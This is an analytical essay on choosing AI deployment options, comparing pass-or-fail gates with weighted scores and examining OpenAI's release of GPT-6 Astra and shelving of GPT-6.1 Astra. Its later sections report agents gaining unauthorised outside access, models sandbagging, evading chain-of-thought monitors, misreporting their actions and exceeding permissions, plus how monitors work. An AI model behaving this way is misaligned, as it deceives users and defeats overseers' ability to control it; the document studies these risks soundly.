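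For the company with the AI agent, the effect of a fall in accuracy depends on how its reviewers respond to extra work. Suppose they check 800 actions a day instead of 400 by spending half as long on each. With s at 0.5 and d still at 0.8, the company would earn $4,000, twice what it earns from 400 actions. If the faster pace reduced d to 0.6, the company would earn nothing. Doubling the volume increases its earnings only if reviewers still catch more than 70 per cent of the errors they see.

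The ranking is less sensitive to d if reviewers stay at 400 checks a day. Suppose pressure from the growing backlog halves d to 0.4 at 2,000 actions but leaves it at 0.8 at 400. The share of errors that safeguards must stop for the largest option to beat the smallest then rises from 80 per cent to about 82 per cent. Even if reviewers caught nothing at 2,000 actions, this threshold would rise only to about 83 per cent. Reviewers see a fifth of the actions at that volume, so their accuracy has a limited effect on the total.

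Strong safeguards could make reviewers less alert. When s rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of actions with an error that the safeguards missed falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. MASAI's designers expected radiologists' sense of how common cancer is to affect their reading, and showed them the risk scores partly so that they would overlook fewer cancers in high-risk images. If rarer errors halved d at every volume, the three options with s at 0.9 would be worth $10,800, $4,800 and $2,800, in the same order as before.

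Low accuracy matters most when safeguards are weak. With s at 0.5 and d below 0.6, the company loses money even on actions that people have reviewed, so it would do better not to deploy the agent. It can estimate d before deciding by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they find, at both the current and planned workloads.

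## Pass-or-fail gates compared with weighted scores

The company in the previous example put a price on each missed error, so enough useful work could always make up for missing more of them. Under a gate, an option that misses a minimum requirement fails however well it does on everything else. In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) propose a gate for releasing AI systems and compare it with three simpler rules.

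### The Audit-as-code study

The gate checks evidence about each system, such as records of its training data and the results of fairness tests, and uses it to calculate two scores between 0 and 1. Traceability measures how well an auditor can reconstruct how a decision came about. Explainability measures whether the system's explanations are faithful, stable and usable. The minimum scores depend on how risky the system is.

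| Risk tier | Risk score | Minimum traceability | Minimum explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Below 0.30 | None | None |
| Low | 0.30–0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moderate | 0.50–0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.70–0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Critical | 0.85 and above | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A system that meets both minimums still fails if required evidence is missing or if any of three blockers applies. The blockers are a fairness gap of at least 0.10 between groups of people, a serious leak of personal data, and a residual risk of at least 0.25 after testers have tried to make the system misbehave.

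Muhammad and colleagues ran the gate on 1,000 synthetic scenarios involving language models, computer vision, tabular data and time series. The gate passed 409 and failed 591. Evidence was missing in 267 scenarios, the fairness gap was too large in 166, residual risk was too high in 95, and personal data leaked in 56. Some scenarios had several of these faults. Another 125 failed only because a score was below its minimum.

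| Rule | What a system needs to pass | Accuracy | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | All the evidence, both minimum scores and no blocker | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Score-only | Both minimum scores | 0.780 | 0.190 |
| Checklist | The documents that a regulation or standard asks for | 0.640 | 0.380 |
| Documentation-only | All the required evidence | 0.590 | 0.410 |

The gate's perfect results follow from the definitions. Accuracy here is the share of decisions that match the gate's own, so the gate's accuracy is always 100%. A false pass is a system that a rule lets through despite a blocker, and the gate has none because it fails every system with a blocker. If one accepts the blockers as the definition of unsafe, the comparison can show how much the simpler rules miss. Showing that the gate is good at finding unsafe systems would take separate evidence, such as incidents after release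 or the verdicts of auditors who hadn't seen the gate's decisions.

The figures for the documentation-only rule also don't fit the rest of the paper. The gate passes only systems with complete evidence, so the documentation-only rule should pass all 409 systems that the gate passes, but the paper reports that it passes 89 per cent of them. The rule should also fail the 267 systems with missing evidence, as the gate does. Agreement on both groups would give an accuracy of 0.676, but the paper reports 0.590.

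Based on the failure counts, the documentation-only rule appears to be worse at stopping unsafe systems than the paper reports. Of the 591 failures, 466 had missing evidence or a blocker, so 199 had a blocker despite complete evidence. At most 317 systems had any blocker. The rule would therefore pass at least 63 per cent of them, whereas the paper reports about 40 per cent.

Muhammad and colleagues also tried the gate on five real models. Three passed, including one that forecasts electricity use. A classifier for toxic comments failed with a fairness gap of 0.12, then passed after adjustments reduced the gap to 0.08. Meta's language model Llama 3 failed because it leaked personal data and had a residual risk of 0.30. The paper reports that it passed with filters and other guardrails. However, its explainability score of 0.67 was below the 0.70 minimum for its tier, so it should still have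 failed under the paper's own rules.

### When no option passes

In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) applied gates to measured performance. He tested six small models that detect whether a driver's eyes are open, a component of drowsiness monitors. To pass, a model had to process 95 per cent of image pairs within 33.3 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. It also had to recognise at least half of the open-eye images and at least half of the blink images in each of 21 tests with noise, blur or altered brightness.

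The fastest model, ShuffleNetV2, took 12.7 milliseconds. It had also come first in an earlier weighted score for accuracy, explainability, efficiency and robustness, under three sets of weights. But in its worst test it recognised none of the images in one of the two classes. The only other model that was fast enough had a worst-case recognition rate of 18 per cent. The model with the highest worst-case recognition rate, 31 per cent, took 53 milliseconds. No model passed, and Florez-Zela didn't relax the limits.

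A weighted score on its own always produces a winner, even when every option is unacceptable. A gate can reject every option, and the failed tests then show what each model needs to improve. Some of the disagreement between the two rules may come from the data, because the weighted score covered only four of the six models and used older measurements. Florez-Zela describes his recognition limit as a screen for comparing models, and a model that met it wouldn't necessarily be safe in a car.

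There is also little evidence elsewhere on whether gates lead to better decisions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure people's skill with generative AI, proposes gates for workplace assessment but reports that none of the studies it reviewed compared them with weighted totals for placing workers.

### One list with three winners

A gate can change which of the three ways to deploy an invoice agent the firm chooses. For example, the firm could require an oversight score of at least 0.5 and then rank the options that pass by their weighted sums.

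| Option | Capability gain | Safeguards | Oversight capacity | Weighted sum | Gate, then weighted sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.635 | Excluded | 0.478 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Narrow | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.485 |

The weighted sum selects Wide, the gate selects Narrow and the Choquet integral selects Medium. The gate suits a firm that refuses to run an agent its staff can hardly check but otherwise accepts trade-offs between the criteria. The Choquet integral also penalises Narrow for having much more oversight than capability.

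The firm has to decide whether oversight still counts in the ranking once an option has passed the gate. If it drops oversight and keeps the other two weights in proportion, Medium ranks above Narrow, 0.60 to 0.50. Dropping oversight makes sense only if review beyond the minimum adds no value.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends a similar two-stage process. Its gate covers matters such as legal prohibitions, discrimination and the lack of an independent way to correct decisions. Weighted scores can then help compare the options that pass. The organisation must define the essential requirements in advance, and may not count a requirement as met when the organisation lacks the data to judge.

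### Other ways to limit compensation

Lexicographic ordering ranks options on the most important criterion and uses the next criterion only to break ties, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. With oversight first, the order is Narrow, Medium, Wide. No amount of capability can make up for missing oversight, but it also can't make up for a trivial shortfall in oversight, so an agent that scored 0.91 on oversight and did no useful work would rank above Narrow.

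Treating small differences as ties can make matters worse. Suppose the firm ignores differences in oversight of up to 0.05 and compares capability instead.

| Option | Oversight capacity | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The rule ranks option X above Y and Y above Z on capability, but Z above X on oversight, so its rankings form a cycle. A gate avoids this because it uses oversight only to check whether each option meets the minimum, before it compares the options on anything else.

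ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy and his colleagues began to develop in the 1960s, compares options in pairs and uses a veto. One option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough weight, and if it doesn't trail by more than a veto threshold on any criterion. Suppose the required weight is 0.65. Without a veto, Wide outranks Medium because it is better on capability and equal on safeguards, two criteria with a combined weight of 0.7. If the firm sets a veto threshold of 0.30 for oversight, Wide no longer outranks Medium because it trails by 0.35 on that criterion.

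The veto leaves Medium and Wide unranked, so the firm has to choose between them in some other way. Whether the veto applies also depends on the other options being compared. If every option had an oversight score of 0.25, none would trigger the veto, but the gate would reject them all.

Another approach limits compensation without ending it. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores an agent's behaviour, the quality of its instructions and data, its compliance and its governance. He combines the four scores with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so one low score reduces the total sharply. For Wide, the calculation would be:

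0.95^0.4 × 0.60^0.3 × 0.25^0.3 = 0.555

Medium ranks first with 0.600, ahead of Narrow with 0.572. But Wide would overtake Medium if its safeguards score rose from 0.60 to 0.79, even if staff still checked only a few payments. Bousetouane therefore adds a gate that caps the final score below the level required for release if an agent has a serious fault, such as a prohibited use or missing mandatory evidence. He is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates this index.

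*Right-to-Act* (2026), which proposes a gate for an AI system's individual actions, proves that a weighted score can approve an action that a gate would block for failing a requirement. The proof assumes that the other criteria can reach the required total by themselves. The paper also claims that no choice of weights can guarantee that a requirement is met unless the score becomes a hard constraint.

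In principle, large enough weights can reproduce a pass-or-fail gate. To accept every option with an oversight score of 0.50 and reject every option with 0.49, the firm would have to give oversight more than 100 times the combined weight of the other two criteria. Those weights would be useless for ranking the remaining options, because capability would matter only between options with nearly equal oversight.

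### Objections to gates

A gate set at 0.50 rejects an option with an oversight score of 0.49 and passes one with a score of 0.51, although hardly anyone can measure oversight that precisely. If the standard error is 0.05, an option with a true score of 0.52 fails the gate about a third of the time, and one with a true score of 0.48 passes about as often.

The Audit-as-code study shows that many systems can score close to a gate's minimum. Lowering the minimum scores by about 0.05 in the low and moderate tiers let another 88 systems pass, or 70 per cent of those that had failed only on a score. In another test, small changes to the weights and scores reversed 6 per cent of the gate's decisions.

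The exact minimum matters less when the options score far from it. Wide scores 0.25 on oversight, so Narrow wins at any minimum above that, up to 0.90. If an option scores near the minimum, an organisation can collect more evidence or attach conditions. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives an invented example of a robot with a high weighted average but a poor score for coping with unfamiliar situations. The robot may still operate, but only under closer supervision until it proves reliable.

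Adding gates also increases the chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable option. *From 5G smart hospitals to 6G-enabled learning hospitals* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives hospital leaders a checklist for investing in advanced networks. An answer of "No" or "Unclear" to any of the first six questions stops large-scale investment. Suppose assessors correctly answer "Yes" to each question for 90 per cent of suitable projects, and their mistakes are independent. Only about 53 per cent of suitable projects would then pass all six. Rejecting the rest may be acceptable if a bad project would do great harm and a good one can apply again.

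A gate also gives no credit for exceeding the minimum. If the firm ignores oversight once an option passes the gate, managers could cut Narrow's review from 0.90 to 0.50 without affecting Narrow's rank. Keeping oversight as a weighted criterion preserves some incentive to exceed the minimum.

People can also pass a gate by adding documents without improving the model. In the Audit-as-code study, the electricity model failed the version of the gate based on EU rules because it had no data protection impact assessment. The remedy was to add the record, with no change to the model. An image classifier failed because it lacked a note explaining the system to people, and one paragraph fixed this. Such documents may be worth having, but they don't make a model's forecasts or classifications more accurate.

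Bousetouane warns that a firm can comply on paper while its governance remains weak. His rule that missing evidence counts as a failure addresses gaps in the file but not misleading evidence. For example, the invoice firm could reach an oversight score of 0.5 by having staff approve half of the payments without reading them. A gate based on the share of planted errors that staff catch would be harder to pass with unread approvals.

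### A minimum that rises with capability

A fixed gate can overlook factual dependence, because the amount of review an agent needs may grow with the amount of work it does. The company with the customer-accounts agent could instead limit the number of missed errors to M a day. Rearranging the formula for missed errors gives the share of actions that reviewers must check:

minimum share = (1 − M / (N × e × (1 − s))) / d

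The other symbols mean the same as before, and a negative result means no review is necessary. Suppose the limit is 2.4 missed errors a day, and the error rate (e = 0.01), reviewers' accuracy (d = 0.8) and weaker safeguards (s = 0.5) are the same as in the earlier example.

| Actions a day | Minimum share reviewed | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 50% | 400 |
| 1,600 | 87.5% | 1,400 |
| 2,400 | 100% | 2,400 |

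Tripling the agent's output requires six times as many reviews. A fixed gate that requires review of 50 per cent of actions would allow 2,400 actions a day with only 1,200 reviews, and 7.2 errors would get through. Beyond 2,400 actions, even reviewing every action would not keep errors within the limit, and the company would need better safeguards or more accurate reviewers. If safeguards stopped 90 per cent of errors, the company could run 2,400 actions a day within the limit without any review.

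A gate on missed errors accounts for capability, safeguards and oversight together. But to apply it, the company has to estimate e, s and d, whereas it can count the share of actions reviewed.

Risk tiers are a cruder way to raise the minimum, and AI developers do something similar when they require stronger safeguards above a capability threshold. But tiers create new boundaries that people can dispute. In the Audit-as-code study, a system with an explainability score of 0.65 can pass with a risk score of 0.69 but not 0.70, so its developers have a reason to seek a slightly lower risk assessment.

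In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) review research that favours more human involvement as the stakes and uncertainty rise. They also point out that perhaps the strongest reason to automate is the need to do far more work, which requires letting some cases run without human intervention. An organisation may therefore want to reduce review just when a larger system needs more of it.

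### Finding a mix that everyone accepts

When several stakeholders each set their own minimum, there may be no option that all of them accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* examines whether a lottery over the options could satisfy everyone. In a lottery, an organisation assigns each case to an option at random with fixed probabilities, for example by sending 90 per cent of requests to one model and 10 per cent to another.

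Each stakeholder assigns every option a value between 0 and 1 and accepts a mix if its average value reaches a personal minimum. The paper gives this example:

| Stakeholder | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Value of option 3 | Minimum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Every option has at least one opponent, but all three stakeholders accept a mix of 25 per cent option 1, 60 per cent option 2 and 15 per cent option 3. The mix has an average value of 0.64 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.32 for C.

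The organisation doesn't know the numbers in the table. It can only propose a mix and hear whether a stakeholder accepts it. To learn C's requirement, for example, it can start with option 2, which C rejects, and option 3, which C accepts. It then proposes mixes of the two and keeps halving the range in which C's answer changes. C starts to accept when option 3 makes up 12.5 per cent of the mix. With m options, m − 1 such turning points are enough to work out everything the organisation needs to know about one stakeholder.

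Learning every stakeholder's requirement would take many questions, so the paper's algorithm learns only the requirements of stakeholders who reject a proposal.

1. The algorithm proposes option 1 alone. A accepts and B rejects, so the algorithm learns B's requirement.
2. Among the mixes that B would accept, it proposes the one with the most of option 1, which is 37.5 per cent option 1 and 62.5 per cent option 2. A accepts and C rejects, so it learns C's requirement.
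3. It proposes about 30 per cent option 1, 58 per cent option 2 and 12 per cent option 3, which meets the requirements of B and C. A accepts, and the search ends.

A has answered only three yes-or-no questions. If no mix meets the requirements learned so far, the algorithm has proved that unanimous agreement is impossible. This would happen if one stakeholder insisted on at least 60 per cent of option 1 and another on at least 60 per cent of option 2. The organisation then needs new options or better safeguards, because further searching can't help.

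For n stakeholders, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest step in the stakeholders' values and minimums. A randomised version needs fewer on average when there are many stakeholders and few options. Any method that is always correct needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to n. Good guesses about who is likely to object also reduce the number of questions. The paper assumes that people answer consistently and does not consider strategic answers. A stakeholder who exaggerates a minimum could pull the mix towards a favourite option or prevent agreement altogether.

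Another difficulty is that the minimums apply to averages. If the invoice firm required an average oversight score of 0.5, it could send 61 per cent of its invoices to Wide and the rest to Narrow, even though Wide alone fails the gate. The well-checked invoices would compensate for the poorly checked ones, which a gate is supposed to prevent.

The effect on the Choquet integral is just as large. Applying the integral to the average scores of the earlier mix of 44 per cent Wide and 56 per cent Narrow gives about 0.62, which is better than Medium. But each payment goes through either Wide or Narrow, and averaging the integral's values for the two options gives only 0.48. The firm should use the lower figure if it wants capability and oversight together on each payment, because reviewing one invoice doesn't catch an error in another.

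## How OpenAI and Anthropic chose among forms of release

OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. When either company finishes a model, it must decide who may use it and for what. The invoice firm faces the same problem, but with far fewer users and much less serious possible harms. OpenAI handles it mainly with gates, which it applied to two models in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra but limited access to the model's strongest cybersecurity functions, and it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor test results.

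### Five forms of release

A developer can choose among roughly five forms of release.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Main limits on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Researchers who train and test it | Isolation from the internet and other systems |
| Internal use | The developer's employees | Monitoring and restricted permissions |
| Vetted customers | People or organisations the developer has checked | Identity checks and usage monitoring |
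| Public release with restrictions | Any customer, but without some functions | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Full release | Anyone, with every function | Few, especially if the developer publishes the model itself |

Different forms of release count as separate deployment options because the same model can be acceptable in one form and unacceptable in another. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, may require a new assessment.

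A developer can also combine these forms by offering a model's ordinary functions to the public and its most dangerous ones only to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Wider access gives more people a chance to copy a model as well as misuse it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attackers who train a second model on the outputs of the first, and so gain similar capabilities without the original safeguards. The model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable to them. In OpenAI's simulated attacks, the average success rate at extracting this reasoning was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

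### High and Critical capability

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one with Critical capability could open an unprecedented route.

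| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Sufficient safeguards during development too; no further development until OpenAI has specified what they are |

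OpenAI tests for these thresholds with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and has the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since outsiders may later find ways to make it perform better.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and a separate report on the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest other conditions of release. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision. This process is less automatic than the gate in the Audit-as-code study, where a single blocker meant failure.

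### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Before OpenAI releases a model with High or Critical capability, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considers two sources of risk, malicious users and a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions). The company must identify every plausible known route to severe harm and, for each, support at least one claim about why it is closed.

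For malicious users, there are three possible claims: the model reliably refuses to help, monitors catch misuse before it does unacceptable harm, or the people with access can be trusted. For a misaligned model, OpenAI can claim that the model

- cannot carry out the harm by itself,
- applies human values consistently,
- follows instructions that rule the harm out,
- works under effective oversight, or
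- lacks the access it would need.

OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and the minimum level it must reach. Its framework contains examples of suitable tests, such as having experts attack the safeguards, but no minimum values and no numerical limit on residual risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the standard for High capability as "super vague", on the grounds that sufficiently minimising a risk sounds like the right requirement at any level of capability, so readers learn little about this one. The criticism is fair, but requiring safeguards to stop the same percentage of misuse attempts for every model would not solve the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that people make 100 serious attempts at misuse a year, 1 per cent of which would succeed without safeguards. If safeguards stop 90 per cent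 of the attempts, the expected number of severe incidents is 0.1 a year. If a more capable model raises the success rate without safeguards to 10 per cent, the expected number rises to 1, and safeguards would have to stop 99 per cent of the attempts to bring it back to 0.1.

A more capable model needs more effective safeguards to keep risk at the same acceptable level. OpenAI could publish that level, or the minimum effectiveness it chose for each release, without committing to one percentage for every model.

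### The framework's overdue revision

When OpenAI published the current framework in April 2025, it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, it classified Astra as Critical. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised a revision covering training as well as deployment, but OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December.

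OpenAI has instead announced new rules in separate posts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework for it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

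A separate Frontier Governance Framework deals with OpenAI's legal duties, and there too OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

The delay matters because the rule requires development to stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical capability. OpenAI did pause some of its work. Its two main requirements for Critical cyber capability are that safeguards robustly prevent serious misuse and quickly contain the model's own unauthorised actions. But OpenAI set these out in the same post in which it concluded that Astra was ready for release, so outsiders had no previously published standard to compare the model with. Tanboga's heart-trial simulation avoided this problem by freezing the parameters before anyone saw the results.

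### GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but its development coincided with OpenAI's response.

In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned run for longer.

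*Path to Astra* (2026) explains why OpenAI rated Astra Critical and why it released the model. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, based on evidence about misuse and misalignment.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prohibited cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
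| Tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

In the first test, the share of requests that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of about 4.8. If Astra's greater skill made each successful request five times as likely to lead to severe harm, the risk would be slightly higher than before with better refusals alone. An attacker could also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 per cent.

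In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers to detect prohibited requests, looks for patterns across an account's conversations, and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. These added safeguards are meant to catch persistent attackers. The refusal rate doesn't measure how well refusals and the other safeguards work together.

The second test recorded no attempts, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. If there were 100 tests, for example, a true rate of up to about 3 per cent would still be consistent with seeing none. OpenAI ran this comparison without its usual cyber safeguards, so the figures don't describe normal use.

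OpenAI then released Astra to the public while limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive users. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity agents, on its *Safety* news page.

In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the restrictions will prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. The safeguards can also interrupt tasks unrelated to security, especially long ones. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. This shifts some of the review to users, who know the task but may approve the action without reading it.

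On the day of the release, OpenAI reported a change that makes Astra harder to oversee. Monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade detection in these tests. Overall, it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

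This is factual dependence between capability and oversight, and it makes some of the other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 90 cases. If they flagged Astra 45 times, Astra might have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved 90 times and been caught half the time. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but both are consistent with the number of flags.

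### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorised scope, continuing without permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

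OpenAI could release the first Astra widely because it could separate the dangerous functions from the rest and restrict them to people it trusted. That approach would work less well for GPT-6.1 Astra. Vetting customers reduces the risk from malicious users, but it doesn't protect honest customers from a model that misreports its own actions. Such a model also weakens oversight, because a reviewer who relies on its account will miss some errors.

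Accounts differ on why OpenAI shelved the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to Mowshowitz, chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

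The accounts are compatible but imply different rules. If the model failed a gate, no increase in useful work could have made up for its deception, but if OpenAI simply judged it a poor product, a large enough improvement elsewhere might have. The published evidence doesn't show which rule OpenAI applied.

Withholding the model also had a limited downside, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and lost only the additional benefit of the newer version. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further, so some of its investment remained useful.

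OpenAI has since published evaluation results for GPT-6.2. *How we measure alignment* explains that the tests include checks for the same two kinds of fault, hiding obstacles from users and exceeding permissions. OpenAI warns that models may recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are more reliable for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

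### From research to external deployment

In the November post, OpenAI says it relies on different safeguards as a model moves from research to internal use and then to outside customers. Each move requires a safety review.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Tools and systems that employees use | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
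| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to, within limits | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring as a further layer |

Early in training, OpenAI knows little about how a model will behave, so it limits what the model can reach. Isolation has few drawbacks at this stage because no customers are using the model. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find and close gaps in the isolation.

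The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that when OpenAI uses a model internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. Complete isolation would prevent much of the model's useful work, such as helping to maintain code, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model's alignment and on controls over particular actions.

Isolating a model prevents much harm when its alignment is uncertain, but less when there is strong evidence that it stays within its instructions. Isolation also prevents more useful work at each later stage. A fixed weight for isolation would not reflect either change. OpenAI says it instead judges whether the protections together suit a model's capabilities and access.

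A deceptive model could weaken several safeguards at once, since it may break its instructions, hide this in its reasoning and mislead its reviewer. Isolation is less exposed to deception because blocking internet access doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

### Monitoring as oversight capacity

No group of people could read everything a widely used model does, so OpenAI uses other models for most of the monitoring. In the system it described in August, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text that a model produces at each step. The detectors pass possible problems to larger models, which examine the reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. If the larger models find a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.

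OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though the share varies between tasks. When the supply of computing power is fixed, this oversight reduces capability. A developer that could run 120 units of work without monitoring could run 100 with it, or about 17 per cent less.

Automated monitoring has an important advantage over the human reviewers in breast screening and software development, because it can grow in proportion to the work. If activity doubles, monitoring costs twice as much but still covers the same share of it. By the time of the November post, OpenAI monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools.

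People are still scarce at the last step, investigating alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents perform a million tasks a day, monitors send one in 10,000 to a person, and each alert takes 30 minutes to investigate. That is 50 hours of work a day. If the number of tasks grows tenfold, it becomes 500 hours, unless the monitors send a smaller share to people.

Oversight capacity also depends on speed. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection even if everyone meets these targets. Once a person orders a stop, a newer system called Control Room can prevent further output from research tasks within 35 seconds, according to IT之家.

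Actual responses have been faster in at least one case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged a September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident, so it was testing the system on a problem it already knew about.

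The August post gives the cost of monitoring and the target times, but not the share of harmful actions that monitors catch, which is d in the formula for missed errors. Without d, readers cannot tell from the 20 per cent or the 30 minutes how much harm monitoring prevents. Astra's greater ability to evade monitors suggests that d may fall as models improve, even if monitors examine everything.

### Release decisions as rankings

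OpenAI's decisions resemble a two-stage rule, though it doesn't describe them as rankings. It first excludes forms of release with insufficient safeguards, then appears to favour the most useful of the rest. The Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend changes that disrupt a release as little as possible, and OpenAI says it wants to expand access to Astra as it improves the safeguards.

An invented example shows how capability affects the choice under this rule. A developer scores the benefit of each form of release, estimates its residual risk in arbitrary units, and rejects any form with a risk above 1. For simplicity, the benefits are the same for both models.

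| Form of release | Benefit | Risk: older model | Risk: new model, same safeguards | Risk: new model, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal use | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Vetted customers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Public release with restrictions | 80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Full release | 100 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 1.13 |

The developer gives the older model a full release. The new model is five times as dangerous, so with the same safeguards only vetted customers may use it. Stronger safeguards remove three quarters of the risk, which is enough for a restricted public release but not for a full one. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra looks most like this last case.

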